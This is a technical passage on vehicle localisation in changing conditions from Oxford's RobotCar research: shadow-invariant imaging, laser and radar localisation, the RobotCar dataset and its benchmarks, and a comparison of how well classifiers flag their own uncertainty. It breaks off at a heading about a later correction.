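Shadows can also be dealt with before matching starts. In *Illumination Invariant Imaging*, Maddern, Stewart and colleagues (2014) converted each colour image into a greyscale image whose values depend on what the surfaces are made of and hardly at all on the daylight.

The conversion rests on a simplified model of a camera. Assume that each of the three colour channels responds to a single wavelength $\lambda_i$, and that daylight has the spectrum of a glowing hot body at temperature $T$. The logarithm of a channel's response $R_i$ then splits into three parts:

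$$\log R_i = \log(GI) + \log\!\left(2hc^2\lambda_i^{-5}S_i\right) - \frac{hc}{k_B T \lambda_i}$$

The first part holds the intensity of the light, $I$, and the angle at which it strikes the surface, $G$. The second holds the surface's own reflectivity $S_i$ at that wavelength. The third holds the colour of the light, through $T$. The symbols $h$, $c$ and $k_B$ are physical constants. Maddern and colleagues wanted to keep the second part and lose the other two, so they combined the channels as

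$$\mathcal{I} = \log R_2 - \alpha \log R_1 - (1-\alpha)\log R_3$$

The first part is the same in all three channels, and the weights $1$, $-\alpha$ and $-(1-\alpha)$ add up to zero, so it cancels. If a cloud halves the light, all three logarithms fall by the same amount and $\mathcal{I}$ does not move. The third part cancels too, whatever the value of $T$, provided that

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_2} = \frac{\alpha}{\lambda_1} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\lambda_3}$$

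A patch of tarmac in shadow gets less light than the sunlit tarmac beside it, and that light comes from the blue sky. These differences change $I$ and $T$, neither of which appears in the formula. The only setting is $\alpha$, which comes from the camera's data sheet. For a camera whose sensitivity peaks at 470, 540 and 620 nanometres, it is 0.464. Maddern and colleagues found that a value of about 0.49 worked best on real images.

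To test how far this holds, they drove a 670 m loop once an hour for 24 hours and compared images of the same 71 spots. Between 7 in the morning and 8 in the evening, the converted images resembled each other much more than the colour ones did. At night, the conversion made the images less alike. Sodium street lamps and white LED headlamps don't have the spectrum of a hot body at any temperature, so the weights no longer cancel the third part of the sum. Colour images still matched well at night because street lighting doesn't move or change colour.

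To remedy this, Maddern and colleagues switched between coloured 3D laser surveys, matching a single camera against a converted midday survey during the day and a plain colour midnight survey after dark. With only these two surveys, positions were accurate to 0.4 m by day and 0.5 m by night.

Even in daylight, the conversion magnifies noise, particularly on the road just in front of the car, so the localiser finds fewer landmarks close by and relies on distant ones. McManus, Churchill and colleagues found in *Shady Dealings* that speeds computed from converted images were noisier than those from ordinary images and seemed slightly biased. They therefore ran two localisers side by side and used the converted images only when the ordinary ones failed.

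On 15 drives at Begbroke, chosen for difficult light, using the converted images raised the share of images that localised only from 92.2% to 94.7%. But the extra successes shortened the stretches where the car was lost. On one drive, the ordinary localiser lost the car for 90 m under trees, and the converted images covered almost all of the gap. Once the car was lost, the chance that it would travel 100 m before localising again fell from about 40% to 5%. *Illumination Invariant Imaging* repeats these two figures but omits the condition that the car was already lost, which makes both systems look much worse than they were.

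If the conversion stops working, as it does under street lamps, the localiser finds few matches and reports a failure. The slight bias is harder to detect because the matches are plentiful and agree with each other, and only a comparison with another source of speed reveals it.

In *From Dusk till Dawn*, Nelson and colleagues used lights such as street lamps to localise a car at night, much as a spacecraft uses stars to work out which way it is facing. Stars are too far away to show position, but a street lamp can help show it because it is near enough to shift in the image as the car moves.

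### Repainting the image

The conversion formula handles only changes in daylight, so it does not help with snow. Horia Porav, Maddern and Newman took a more general approach in *Adversarial Training for Adverse Conditions* (2018). They trained a neural network to turn an image taken in one condition, such as night, into the image that the same camera might have taken in another, such as day. The localiser then matches corners between the generated image and an ordinary map. Porav and colleagues trained the network to produce images whose corners and descriptors would match well, because an image that looks good to a person can still be useless for localisation.

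In principle, one good visit to each road could then be enough for many conditions. In exchange, training needs many images from every condition the car will meet, and the car has to do extra computing on each image as it drives.

Failures are harder to detect with repainted images. Where a night image is black, the network fills the space with what its training images usually had there, so it may draw windows on a blank wall. A corner detector finds nothing in a black image, so it is clear that the localiser is lost, but it finds plenty in a repainted one. The usual test, that enough matches must agree on one position, should reject most invented corners because nothing would make their matches agree. Failing that test is still a weaker sign that the localiser is lost than finding no corners at all.

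### Using everything at once

Linegar's thesis ends with a localiser called Dub4 that combines most of these methods. It uses path memory to pick the experiences, looks for two types of corner-like feature in both the grey and the converted images, and searches the colour image with the place-trained patches. It then uses all the matches in a single position calculation.

Combining patches and corners worked better than running them separately and choosing the better result. In bad light, most corner matches are wrong, and the few good ones are hard to pick out. The patches give few matches, but most are correct, and they are enough to estimate a rough position. The program can then keep the corner matches that agree with that position and use them to refine it.

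Dub4's remaining failures all come from relying on one camera. A low sun ahead, an unlit street or a raindrop on the lens makes every method fail at once. In open fields the only landmarks are on the horizon, so the car can determine its heading but not its position. Linegar mostly suggested hardware changes: more cameras pointing in different directions, infrared lighting, and GPS for the fields, where it works best.

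### Lasers and radar

A laser scanner supplies its own light, so the sun's position makes little difference to it. Maddern and colleagues used one on the RobotCar's rear bumper that measured a single slice of the street at a time. As the car moved, their program stacked ten seconds of slices into a 3D strip and flattened it into an overhead picture of heights and reflectance. It then laid the picture over an earlier strip at a grid of slightly different positions and headings, and scored the fit at each.

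Scoring the whole grid gives the program a measure of uncertainty as well as a best position. If only one position fits well, the uncertainty is low. If a long row of positions fits about equally well, as along a plain wall, the uncertainty is high in that direction. The program saves a new experience when this uncertainty passes a threshold, whereas the camera system bases that decision on how many localisers succeeded.

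The group drove an 8 km route through central Oxford six times between July 2013 and August 2014. The program saved all of the first drive, 38% of the second and 1% of the sixth. On the last drive, the typical error was 7 cm across the road and 38 cm along it. The error along the road was larger because kerbs and walls run the length of a street, while fewer features show how far along it the car is. Dub4, which used a camera, later had errors of 19 cm across and 27 cm along on different drives. The error across the road matters more for staying in a lane.

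Maddern and colleagues also checked whether the program's stated uncertainty was accurate. They divided each squared error by the variance the program had given for it. With three quantities to estimate (two for position and one for heading), the results should average 3 if the stated uncertainty is accurate. The average on the last drive was 1.13, so the program generally overstated its uncertainty. They concluded that it was unlikely to report a wrong position with high confidence. The average doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a single overconfident error, which is the dangerous case, would barely change an average over thousands of estimates.

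Even with lasers, some places need several visits. One experience was enough for many parts of the route, but others needed two to five because of parked cars, traffic and new buildings. The scanner on the bumper also has to move to build its strip, so a car that has just switched on can locate itself only by GPS until it starts moving.

The group later took up radar for use in bad weather, and it also works in the dark. Radar images are coarser and noisier than laser scans, and they can show objects that aren't there because radar waves bounce between walls and vehicles. A localiser has to learn which returns to ignore.

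### Whether many visits are still worth storing

Each of these methods reduces the number of experiences a map needs. On a private estate at Cornbury, where the only landmarks were trees and bushes, Dub4 used two experiences, roughly one for winter and one for summer. It localised the other 18 drives with no gap longer than 29 m. Churchill and Newman's original program had stored about 12 routes' worth of data at Begbroke in three months. The roads and tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the reduction is clear enough.

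Central Oxford needed more experiences. Linegar used 15 there, and the gaps got markedly longer when he cut the number to ten and then five. He attributes this to building works during the 18 months of recording, which closed roads and forced detours, leaving some stretches with far fewer visits in the map than others. No method of handling changed light would have helped on a street the car had not driven before.

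He points out that even a localiser unaffected by light, weather or season would need new experiences when the structure of a place changes. *Made to Measure* adds a second reason to store more visits. When Linegar and colleagues localised one drive in several maps, the failures fell in different parts of the route for different maps, so a second visit would probably fill many of the gaps left by the first, even in the same weather.

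Much of the work on appearance has since moved to learned features. Networks such as SuperPoint learn from large collections of images to find and describe landmarks, so they don't need retraining for each place. General-purpose vision models such as Meta's DINOv2, which learned from more than a hundred million unlabelled images, produce descriptions of a whole scene that change much less with the light than FAB-MAP's visual words do. This weakens the case for storing a separate visit for each lighting condition, but it doesn't affect Linegar's argument about structure. Systems from 2026, such as OpenNavMap, still combine visits.

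The Oxford work never settled when to delete an experience. Linegar left this as an open problem, because a program would have to distinguish a street temporarily covered in snow from one that the council has rebuilt. Path memory reduces the problem, since the program stops choosing experiences that no longer match, but the outdated experiences still take up disk space.

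## Testing on a year of driving: the Oxford RobotCar Dataset

The experiments described so far are hard to compare because each used its own drives, and several checked the localiser only against visual odometry, which cannot show whether a position is right. A comparison needs shared recordings and a ground truth, meaning reference positions to score against. The Oxford group published its recordings in 2016, but a ground truth accurate enough to score a good localiser was not available until 2020.

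### What the car recorded

Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues describe the recordings, known as the Oxford RobotCar Dataset, in *1 Year, 1000km*. Between 6 May 2014 and 13 December 2015, people manually drove the RobotCar more than 100 times round a route of about 10 km through central Oxford, covering 1,010 km and collecting 23 terabytes of data. Maddern and colleagues report an average of two drives a week, although about 100 drives in 19 months is closer to one a week.

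Six cameras took almost 20 million images. Three were in a forward-facing stereo unit, and the others were wide-angle cameras facing left, right and backwards. Two laser scanners measured the street in single slices, like the one on the rear bumper that the group used for localisation, and a third faced forward to detect obstacles. A unit combining GPS with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, estimated the car's position 50 times a second.

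The group stored each sensor's raw data, without compression or filtering, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need. The shadow-removing conversion from the previous section, for example, depends on precise colour values that image compression alters.

The Oxford Robotics Institute lists 14 labels for the drives. Half describe light and weather (sun, clouds, overcast, rain, snow, dusk, night), and half describe things that make a drive awkward to use, such as roadworks, detours and poor GPS. Each label covers a whole drive, so a drive labelled "rain" can include dry stretches.

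The dataset is valuable because it contains repeated drives along the same route. KITTI, the best-known driving dataset of the time, was recorded over five days of good weather around Karlsruhe. It works well for testing whether a program can measure depth or find cars in an image, but the car did not return to the same places at different times, so researchers cannot use it to test whether last month's map still works today. Repeated drives also help researchers explain failures. If a localiser fails at a junction in the snow, they need drives through the same junction in other weather to tell whether the snow or the junction was the cause.

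The RobotCar drives also recorded construction in the city. Builders redeveloped one junction over several months from late 2014, diverting traffic while they worked and replacing the traffic lights with a roundabout. Researchers can use the junction to test Linegar's argument about structural change.

### Where the car really was

Maddern and colleagues advise against using the GPS and inertial positions as ground truth, especially for drives many months apart, although the abstract of their 2016 paper calls them "ground truth". Reception was good on most drives, but it was poor in some streets, where the estimated position drifted. Occasionally the car lost reception and the position was badly wrong over a large part of the route.

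Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time Kinematic Ground Truth for the Oxford RobotCar Dataset*, measured this for one drive. The GPS and inertial positions were off by 1.24 m in latitude, 1.06 m in longitude and 6.92 m in height. The typical horizontal error was therefore about 1.6 m. Two localisers with true errors of 20 cm and 50 cm would get nearly the same score against this reference, about 1.64 m and 1.71 m, if their errors were unrelated to those of the GPS.

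To fix this, the group went back to the raw satellite and inertial readings, which it had not released, and combined them with data from a base station, a GPS receiver at a fixed, surveyed point. The difference between the station's surveyed position and its GPS position gives the error in the satellite signals at that moment. The error is nearly the same for a car a few kilometres away, so software can subtract it. The station was in Kidlington, 8.2 km from central Oxford, and stayed in the same place throughout, so drives from May 2014 and November 2015 share the same coordinates. The technique is called real-time kinematic positioning, although here the group processed the data years after the drives.

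The 2020 release of reference positions covers 72 traversals, about 650 km. Estimated errors are typically under 15 cm in latitude and longitude, under 25 cm in height and under 0.1 degrees in heading. Maddern and colleagues call this "centimetre-accurate", which is generous for errors of that size, and they report no check against an independent survey. The reference is accurate enough to easily distinguish a localiser with 20 cm errors from one with 50 cm errors, but not to rank two good laser systems, since the group's own laser localiser had a typical error across the road of 7 cm.

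### Setting up a fair test

To test a localiser on these recordings, a researcher first chooses some drives to build the map and others as queries, on which the localiser must find its position. Both sets must cover the same streets, because a localiser cannot find its position on a road that is missing from its map. They should be far enough apart in time for the light, the season and the parked cars to change.

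A program that learns from images also needs its data split by place. If a network trains on one street in ten kinds of weather and then gets a query from the same street in an eleventh, a high score might only mean that it has memorised the street. The network should train on one part of the route and answer queries from another, for which it has only the map drives. Researchers should also tune any settings on a part of the route that they don't use for testing.

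Toft, Sattler and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions*, score a method by the share of query images it places within both a given distance and a given angle of the true position and orientation. They use three levels: 25 cm and 2 degrees, 50 cm and 5 degrees, and 5 m and 10 degrees. The effect of a heading error grows with distance. An error of 2 degrees shifts a kerb 20 m ahead by about 70 cm, and one of 10 degrees shifts it by about 3.5 m. Only the strictest level is much use for steering. The loosest is enough for choosing which part of the map to search, but an error of 5 m can put the car in the opposite lane.

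Evaluators must also choose what to average. A hypothetical test set has 1,000 query images, 900 from daytime and 100 from night.

| | Day (900 images) | Night (100 images) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localiser A | 98% | 10% | 89.2% |
| Localiser B | 90% | 85% | 89.5% |

The overall scores are nearly the same, but A is useless after dark. The overall score also depends on how many night images the test includes. If half the images were taken at night, A would score 54% and B 87.5%. Scores for each condition don't depend on this mix, so a test should report at least night and rain separately.

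An average over places can hide just as much. Hussaini, Fischer and Milford (2026), in *Automatic Map Density Selection for Locally-Performant Visual Place Recognition*, divided 3.8 km of the RobotCar route into 76 segments of 50 m. They set a target for the share of images in a segment that a place recogniser must match correctly, and then counted the segments that reached it:

$$\text{RAR} = \frac{\text{number of segments that reach the target}}{\text{number of segments}}$$

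They found that the usual score for the whole route predicted the recall achievement rate (RAR) poorly. Two systems can have the same overall score when one is decent everywhere and the other is excellent on most streets and very poor on a few. Their test counts a match within 25 m as correct, which is reasonable for recognising a place but far too loose for driving.

### RobotCar Seasons

Toft, Sattler, Maddern and colleagues built RobotCar Seasons, the best-known test based on the Oxford recordings. Its map comes from one overcast drive in November, and its query images come from nine other drives in different conditions. The team split the map into 49 sections of 100 m and used the wide-angle cameras, so the scores cannot be compared with those of Linegar's Dub4, which used the stereo camera.

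Oxford had not yet released ground-truth positions, so Toft and colleagues made their own by aligning the laser scans from each query drive with those from the map drive. They corrected many alignments by hand where buildings or road layouts had changed, and the typical remaining misfit between the scans was under 10 cm. Researchers commonly match the query images to the map images and take the resulting positions as correct, but the matching succeeds only where the images look alike. The hard images drop out, which makes the test easier than the real task.

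In *Long-Term Visual Localization Revisited*, Toft, Maddern and colleagues (2022) later released about half of the query positions for training and kept the positions of 5,616 images secret. The two halves come from different parts of the route. Researchers upload their position estimates to a server, which scores them.

The table gives results for four methods, mostly from around 2019. The first number in each cell is the percentage of images within 25 cm and 2 degrees, and the second is the percentage within 5 m and 10 degrees.

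| Method | Rain | Snow | Sun | Night | Night, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB-MAP | 12.2 / 92.2 | 3.3 / 28.4 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Active Search | 74.6 / 100 | 56.7 / 99.5 | 37.1 / 88.4 | 2.7 / 12.4 | 1.0 / 21.2 |
| ToDayGAN with learned features | 74.6 / 100 | 62.3 / 100 | 56.2 / 99.1 | 19.9 / 81.0 | 25.6 / 86.7 |
| Asymmetric Hypercolumn Matching | 71.2 / 100 | 62.3 / 100 | 48.2 / 95.5 | 20.8 / 96.9 | 35.0 / 100 |

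Active Search matches corners in the query image to landmarks in a 3D map. It placed 97.7% of images within 5 m of their true positions across all the daytime conditions, but only 16.6% across the two night drives. Pooling all 5,616 images would give about 79%, much as in the invented example. ToDayGAN converts the night image to a day image before searching, which is similar to what Porav and colleagues tried at Oxford. Asymmetric Hypercolumn Matching takes points from the map image and compares each with every part of the query image, so it doesn't need a detector to find the same corner again in a blurred night image. That is probably why it did so well in the dark.

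At the strict level, the best of the methods that Toft and colleagues compared still placed only 27% of the images from the dry night within 25 cm, and 35% of those from the wet night. Most methods did better on the wet night because the cameras used a longer exposure on the dry night, which blurred the images.

Images taken in daytime rain were easy to localise. Even FAB-MAP, by then more than ten years old, placed 92% of them within 5 m of their true positions, compared with fewer than 1% of the sunny images. The rain drive was on 25 November 2014, and the light was probably about as flat as on the overcast November drive used to build the map.

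Each condition in RobotCar Seasons comes from a single drive, so its scores reflect only that drive. The "snow" drive was recorded on the morning of 3 February 2015, and the "night" drive on the evening of 10 December 2014. The "dawn" drive began at 9.14 on a December morning, about an hour after sunrise, and its main difficulty was low sun that overexposed the images.

### The benchmark that Oxford planned

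In the 2016 paper, the Oxford group hoped to offer a public benchmark of its own "in the near future". Pascoe, in *RobotCar Long-Term Autonomy Benchmark*, announced that it would open soon, with the true positions of some drives withheld so that nobody could tune a program to them. In the 2020 paper, the group again expected it soon. That paper says seven drives were withheld but lists eight. All eight are from RobotCar Seasons, and their positions were withheld because releasing them would have given away the answers to that test.

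The benchmark has never opened. In July 2026 the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford Robotcar Dataset* page still listed it as "planned", and people who signed up were still told they would be notified when it was available. RobotCar Seasons has served as the common test instead.

Maddern and colleagues planned to score each localiser's estimates of both its position and its uncertainty, but the RobotCar Seasons server counts only the images that a method places within the error limits. A localiser that reports it is lost gets the same mark as one that gives a wrong position, so the test does not reward localisers for detecting their own failures.

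### The radar extension and later datasets

The group put the RobotCar back on the same route in January 2019 with new sensors. *The Oxford Radar RobotCar Dataset* (Barnes, Gadd and colleagues, 2019) describes 32 drives covering 280 km, again with a person at the wheel. The group added a spinning radar, which measures out to 163 m in every direction four times a second, and two 360-degree 3D laser scanners.

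The reference that comes with the radar data gives the car's motion from one radar scan to the next. Barnes and colleagues computed it by combining visual odometry, FAB-MAP loop closures and GPS. It is probably good, but because it depends on cameras, it is weakest in the conditions where cameras struggle, which are the conditions for which the team was promoting radar.

Other groups quickly began using the dataset. *Radar Odometry for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2023), a survey, calls it the most used dataset for testing radar odometry. The survey also finds that it has too little seasonal variety, snow and fog, which recordings from a single January could hardly have supplied.

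Laser researchers use it too, often in a corrected version called QEOxford. According to *LightLoc++* (2026), this version reduces errors in the GPS and inertial positions by aligning the drives with each other. Recent systems tested on it include *UQ-Loc* (2026), a laser localiser that estimates its own uncertainty.

*LEADER* (2026) uses four drives for training and four for testing. According to the start times in their names, all eight began between noon and half past three in the afternoon, within eight days of each other in January. One test drive started about an hour before a training drive on the same day. The network learns this one route and in effect serves as the map, so the training and test drives can't be split by place. They can be separated only by date, and eight days is a short gap. The test therefore shows how precisely a laser localiser works on a street that has hardly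 changed.

The data has also become harder to get. *MB-Loc* (2026) reports that access to the full radar set was restricted, so it used a thinned-out copy with 4,096 points per laser scan. In late July 2026 the Oxford Robotics Institute stopped processing new download requests until 3 August. The licence for the original set allows only non-commercial use.

Most later Oxford datasets were recorded off the road. The Newer College Dataset was recorded with a hand-held laser scanner and camera around New College, and the Oxford Offroad Radar Dataset with radar on rough tracks in the Scottish Highlands. Oxford Day & Night, which *ImLoc* (2026) uses as a test, consists of images from wearable cameras. It has separate day and night queries, so a method's night score is not averaged with its day score.

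### Results from 2026

In *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models*, Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues (2026) tested a camera localiser against the 2020 ground truth. The localiser first uses a learned description of the whole camera image to find likely places, then passes that image and up to nine map images to a general-purpose network that estimates the camera positions. It also tracks the car over time, so it treats a sudden jump across town as unlikely.

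The map came from drives in March and July 2015, and the queries came from sunny, rainy and overcast drives in August and October. With tracking, the average error was 49 cm and the median was 41 cm. Without tracking, the same network had a higher average error, 1.69 m, but a lower median, 34 cm.

The two figures are consistent if the untracked version is usually precise but occasionally very wrong. It placed 90% of images within about 1.5 m, so for the average to reach 1.69 m, the worst tenth of its errors must average at least 9 m. A car steering by this localiser would be in trouble at those moments, which the median does not reflect.

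Quemada-Torres and colleagues report one figure for all three conditions, so it is unclear whether rain was harder than sun. They included no night drive, and neither did Hussaini and colleagues, whose query drive was at dusk, or the developers of *LEADER*. Learned features have improved a great deal since the RobotCar Seasons table, and night scores have very likely improved with them, but these tests cannot confirm it.

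The results from Quemada-Torres and colleagues can't be compared with those from Hussaini and colleagues, because the sunny and rainy drives that the first group used as queries are the same two that the second group used to build their map. Each choice is sensible by itself, but a working Oxford benchmark would have specified which drives to use for the map and which for queries.

### What the recordings cannot test

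All the original drives follow the same 10 km route through Oxford. Researchers have developed methods on that route for ten years, and some of their findings are probably specific to Oxford, with its narrow streets and stone fronts that change little between seasons. Toft and colleagues found that parks and suburbs in an American dataset were much harder for most methods, because vegetation changes more than walls do.

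The group also used only one car, so the recordings cannot test whether a map made with it would work in another. They wiped the camera lenses and laser windows before every drive, which is good practice for collecting data but excludes the failures a working vehicle would have as dirt slowly built up.

A thousand kilometres is very little driving for studying rare events such as accidents, though it is plenty for studying shadows. If a dangerous failure never occurred in the 1,010 km, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less often than about once every 340 km. Even that assumes that driving the same loop a hundred times is as informative as driving a hundred different roads.

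The dataset's most serious limit for studying autonomy is that a person drove the whole time. If a localiser tested on the recordings is wrong by 2 m, the car still follows the driver's line, so the next image comes from a sensible place. If the localiser were guiding the car, the error would affect the steering and the camera would view the street from an unfamiliar angle, making matching even harder. The recordings also include no moments when a program had to decide whether to slow down or hand over to a person.

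The RobotCar recordings also need more labels before they can be used to score an object detector, because the release labels the weather but not the pedestrians and cars in the images. The group used other data, including drives in Milton Keynes, for its work on predicting detector failures.

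## Choosing a classifier that is unsure when it is wrong

Around 2013, a typical pedestrian detector ran a two-class classifier on many small windows cut from the camera image. For each window it returned a label, "pedestrian" or "background", and a probability. A car that uses the detector to plan its driving relies on the probability as much as on the label.

In 2013, Grimmett and colleagues compared common classifiers to find which return cautious probabilities when they are wrong. In 2016, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues repeated the comparison on more data in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* and worked out what a car would do with each classifier's answers. They later issued a correction withdrawing most of their practical conclusion, though the idea behind the comparison still holds.

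### Accuracy, calibration and introspection

Grimmett and colleagues call a classifier introspective if it is confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. High accuracy does not guarantee this, and neither does calibration, which means that the classifier's stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 windows contain a pedestrian, and a classifier gives every window a 5% chance of containing one. It is 95% accurate, because it labels every window as background and 950 of them are. It is also perfectly calibrated, because 5% of the windows do contain a pedestrian, which matches the chance it gave them. But its confidence is the same on the 50 misses as on the 950 correct answers, so a car cannot use that confidence to pick out the misses.

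A classifier can also be calibrated on familiar images but badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana showed in 2005 that an extra calibration step can correct the probabilities of many poorly calibrated classifiers. That step learns its correction from held-out examples, which normally come from the same source as the training data, so it cannot correct for kinds of images missing from both sets. Grimmett and colleagues wanted uncertainty that grows as an image's features, the numbers that describe it to the classifier, get further from those of the training data.

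### Putting a number on uncertainty

They measured uncertainty with normalised entropy,

$$H_N = -\sum_{i=1}^{c} p_i \log_c p_i$$

where $c$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it takes these values:

| Probabilities of the two classes | Normalised entropy |
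|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 |
| 68% / 32% | 0.90 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.47 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.08 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 0.01 |

The scale is far from even. An entropy of 0.47 sounds like a good deal of doubt, but it corresponds to 90% confidence.

In their 2016 paper, Grimmett and colleagues proposed that a perfectly introspective classifier should be wrong one time in ten when its uncertainty is 0.9. But an entropy of 0.9 corresponds to class probabilities of about 68% and 32%, so a calibrated classifier would be wrong nearly one time in three. They probably meant a probability of 0.9. In that case the proposal only requires calibration, which the classifier that always returns 5% also achieves.

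Entropy also ignores which class is more likely. A 1% chance of a pedestrian has the same entropy as a 99% chance, although the car should drive on in the first case and brake in the second. Entropy is therefore a good measure for comparing classifiers, but the car needs the probability itself to decide whether to brake.

### One boundary or many

Suppose a classifier is trained on 200 stop signs and 200 signs prohibiting lorries, each a point in feature space. Many boundaries would separate the two groups. These boundaries lie close together near the training points and spread apart further out, so a point far from the training data may fall on the stop-sign side of some boundaries and the lorry side of others.

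A support vector machine (SVM) picks the one boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. For a new point it computes a score $f$, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and a calibration step converts the score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(Af+B)}$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ come from held-out examples. If the boundary is straight, the score and the confidence both keep growing with distance from it, even far from any training point.

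Curved boundaries behave differently. The usual way to get one is to measure how similar two points are with a function called a kernel, here

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

which falls towards zero as the points move apart ($l$ sets how quickly). The SVM's score is a weighted sum of these similarities plus a constant. Far from all the training points only the constant is left, so every unfamiliar input gets much the same probability. Nothing guarantees that this probability is a cautious one.

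LogitBoost, another common classifier, also learns a single boundary. It adds up the outputs of 500 small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones, and converts the total into a probability.

A Gaussian process classifier instead averages over all the boundaries that are plausible given the training data, and gives more weight to the likelier ones. For each new point it computes a mean score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which reflects how much the plausible boundaries disagree there. It then averages the probability over that spread:

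$$p(y_*=C_1 \mid X,Y,x_*) = \int \Phi(f_*)\, p(f_* \mid X,Y,x_*)\, df_*$$

Here $x_*$ is the new point, $X$ and $Y$ are the training points and their labels, and $\Phi$ is a curve that turns a score into a probability. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, a common choice, the integral is simply

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

If the mean score is 2, the probability is 96% close to the training data, where $\sigma$ might be 0.5, and 74% further away, where $\sigma$ might be 3. A method that used only the mean would return 98% in both places. Far from the data, the mean under the curved kernel also drifts back towards its starting value, normally zero, so the probability approaches 50%.

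This argument is weaker for a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Its variance grows with distance, but so does its mean, and the ratio $\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ levels off. Its confidence therefore stops rising, which is better than with the linear SVM, but it can level off at a high value.

Averaging takes a lot of memory and computation, because a Gaussian process must store and process a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. Grimmett and colleagues therefore also tested a sparse version, the informative vector machine, which kept only the most informative 40% of the examples in these tests. Their seventh classifier, a random forest, in effect averages over a sample of boundaries. It trains 500 decision trees, each on a different random selection of the data, and returns the share of trees that vote for a class as its probability.

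All of this depends on unfamiliar objects lying far from the training data, which the researchers acknowledged nobody can guarantee. The kernel and the features come from familiar examples, so a strange object may happen to share the features that the classifier uses. Even a Gaussian process will then give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### When should the car stop?

The probability matters because of what the car does with it. Suppose that the car can stop or go, and that there either is an obstacle, with probability $p$, or there is not. Stopping for nothing costs 1, hitting an obstacle costs $L$, and the right action costs nothing. The expected loss of going is $Lp$, and the expected loss of stopping is $1-p$. The car should go only if

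$$Lp < 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If a collision is three times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car goes when the probability of an obstacle is below 0.25. If it is a thousand times as bad, the limit is about 0.001.

Suppose two classifiers both miss the same pedestrian, but one gives a 2% chance that somebody is there and the other gives 0.02%. With $L = 1{,}000$, a car using the first classifier has an expected loss of 20 for going and 0.98 for stopping, so it stops. A car using the second has an expected loss of 0.2 for going and nearly 1 for stopping, so it drives on.

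Grimmett and colleagues argue that engineers should set the costs honestly and let the rule choose the action, rather than adjust a threshold until the robot behaves as they like. Costs are usually easier to estimate than thresholds, and they depend on the job. For automatic emergency braking in a car with a human driver, an unnecessary stop is the worse error because the driver can still catch what the system misses.

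But raising $L$ cannot fix a classifier that gives tiny probabilities to real pedestrians. As $L$ rises, the decision also depends entirely on probabilities near zero, where test data are scarcest. If a classifier gives a near-zero probability to none of 1,000 real obstacles, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such errors is below about three in a thousand.

### Signs the classifiers had never seen

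The cleanest test used pictures of German road signs. Grimmett and colleagues trained each classifier to tell stop signs from signs prohibiting lorries, using 200 pictures of each sign. They described each picture by how well it matched a set of 200 small image patches. On 400 new pictures of the same two signs, all seven classifiers scored a perfect 1.000 on the usual measures, precision and recall.

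They then showed the classifiers five other kinds of sign, such as roadworks, yield and keep left. Neither class is correct for these signs, so the best a two-class classifier can do is return probabilities near 50%. They repeated the test 40 times for each sign, with new patches and samples each time. The figures are the lowest and highest of the five average entropies.

| Classifier | Boundaries | Average entropy on unseen signs |
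|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | one | 0.008 to 0.059 |
| Linear SVM | one | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Non-linear SVM | one | 0.41 to 0.64 |
| Random forest | 500 trees | 0.39 to 0.90 |
| Linear Gaussian process | all plausible | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | all plausible | 0.55 to 0.93 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | all plausible | 0.54 to 0.93 |

LogitBoost's entropies correspond to a confidence of more than 99% that, for example, a yield sign is a stop sign or a ban on lorries. The sparse Gaussian process's confidence ranged from about 65% to about 88%. The difference is large for classifiers that looked identical, though 88% is still rather high for an answer that cannot be right.

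The classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h sign. Grimmett and colleagues attributed this to its similarity to the lorry sign, as both are round with a red rim. Relying on distance works poorly when an unseen object resembles a known one, because the two are close together.

The ranking was also less consistent than the table suggests. In the 2013 version of the test, the linear Gaussian process was less uncertain than the non-linear SVM on three of the five unseen signs. On one sign, the non-linear Gaussian process and the non-linear SVM were nearly tied, at 0.259 and 0.255.

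### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

A car mostly needs to find one kind of object against a background of everything else. The detection tests used traffic lights filmed in Paris, pedestrians from a Daimler dataset and cars from KITTI. Grimmett and colleagues trained on only 200 or 250 examples of the object and 500 of background, because more data would have made the dangerous errors rarer and they wanted enough of them to study.

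The sparse Gaussian process and the non-linear SVM again had similar conventional scores. The Gaussian process found 87.2% of the pedestrians with a precision of 95.3%, and the SVM found 86.9% with a precision of 95.9%. On the cars, the hardest of the three sets, they found 72.5% and 74.9% respectively. The random forest did much worse on both sets, finding only 59.8% of the pedestrians.

They next counted how many right and wrong answers each classifier gave below each level of entropy, as if a robot accepted only the confident answers and asked a person about the rest. The SVMs and LogitBoost were generally more confident, so they gave more correct answers at low entropy but also made more mistakes. The Gaussian processes made few mistakes at low entropy, but the robot would have to refer more of their correct answers to a person. The random forest was unsure about nearly everything, so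 it avoided confident mistakes but was of little use.

Finally, Grimmett and colleagues ran the stop-or-go rule on the test windows and raised the penalty for a missed object from 1 to 10 million. In the original results, the SVMs' total penalties climbed steeply because they had missed objects while almost certain that none were there. The researchers concluded that classifiers that average over many models would "cause fewer catastrophic accidents" even where their conventional scores were worse.

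### The correction

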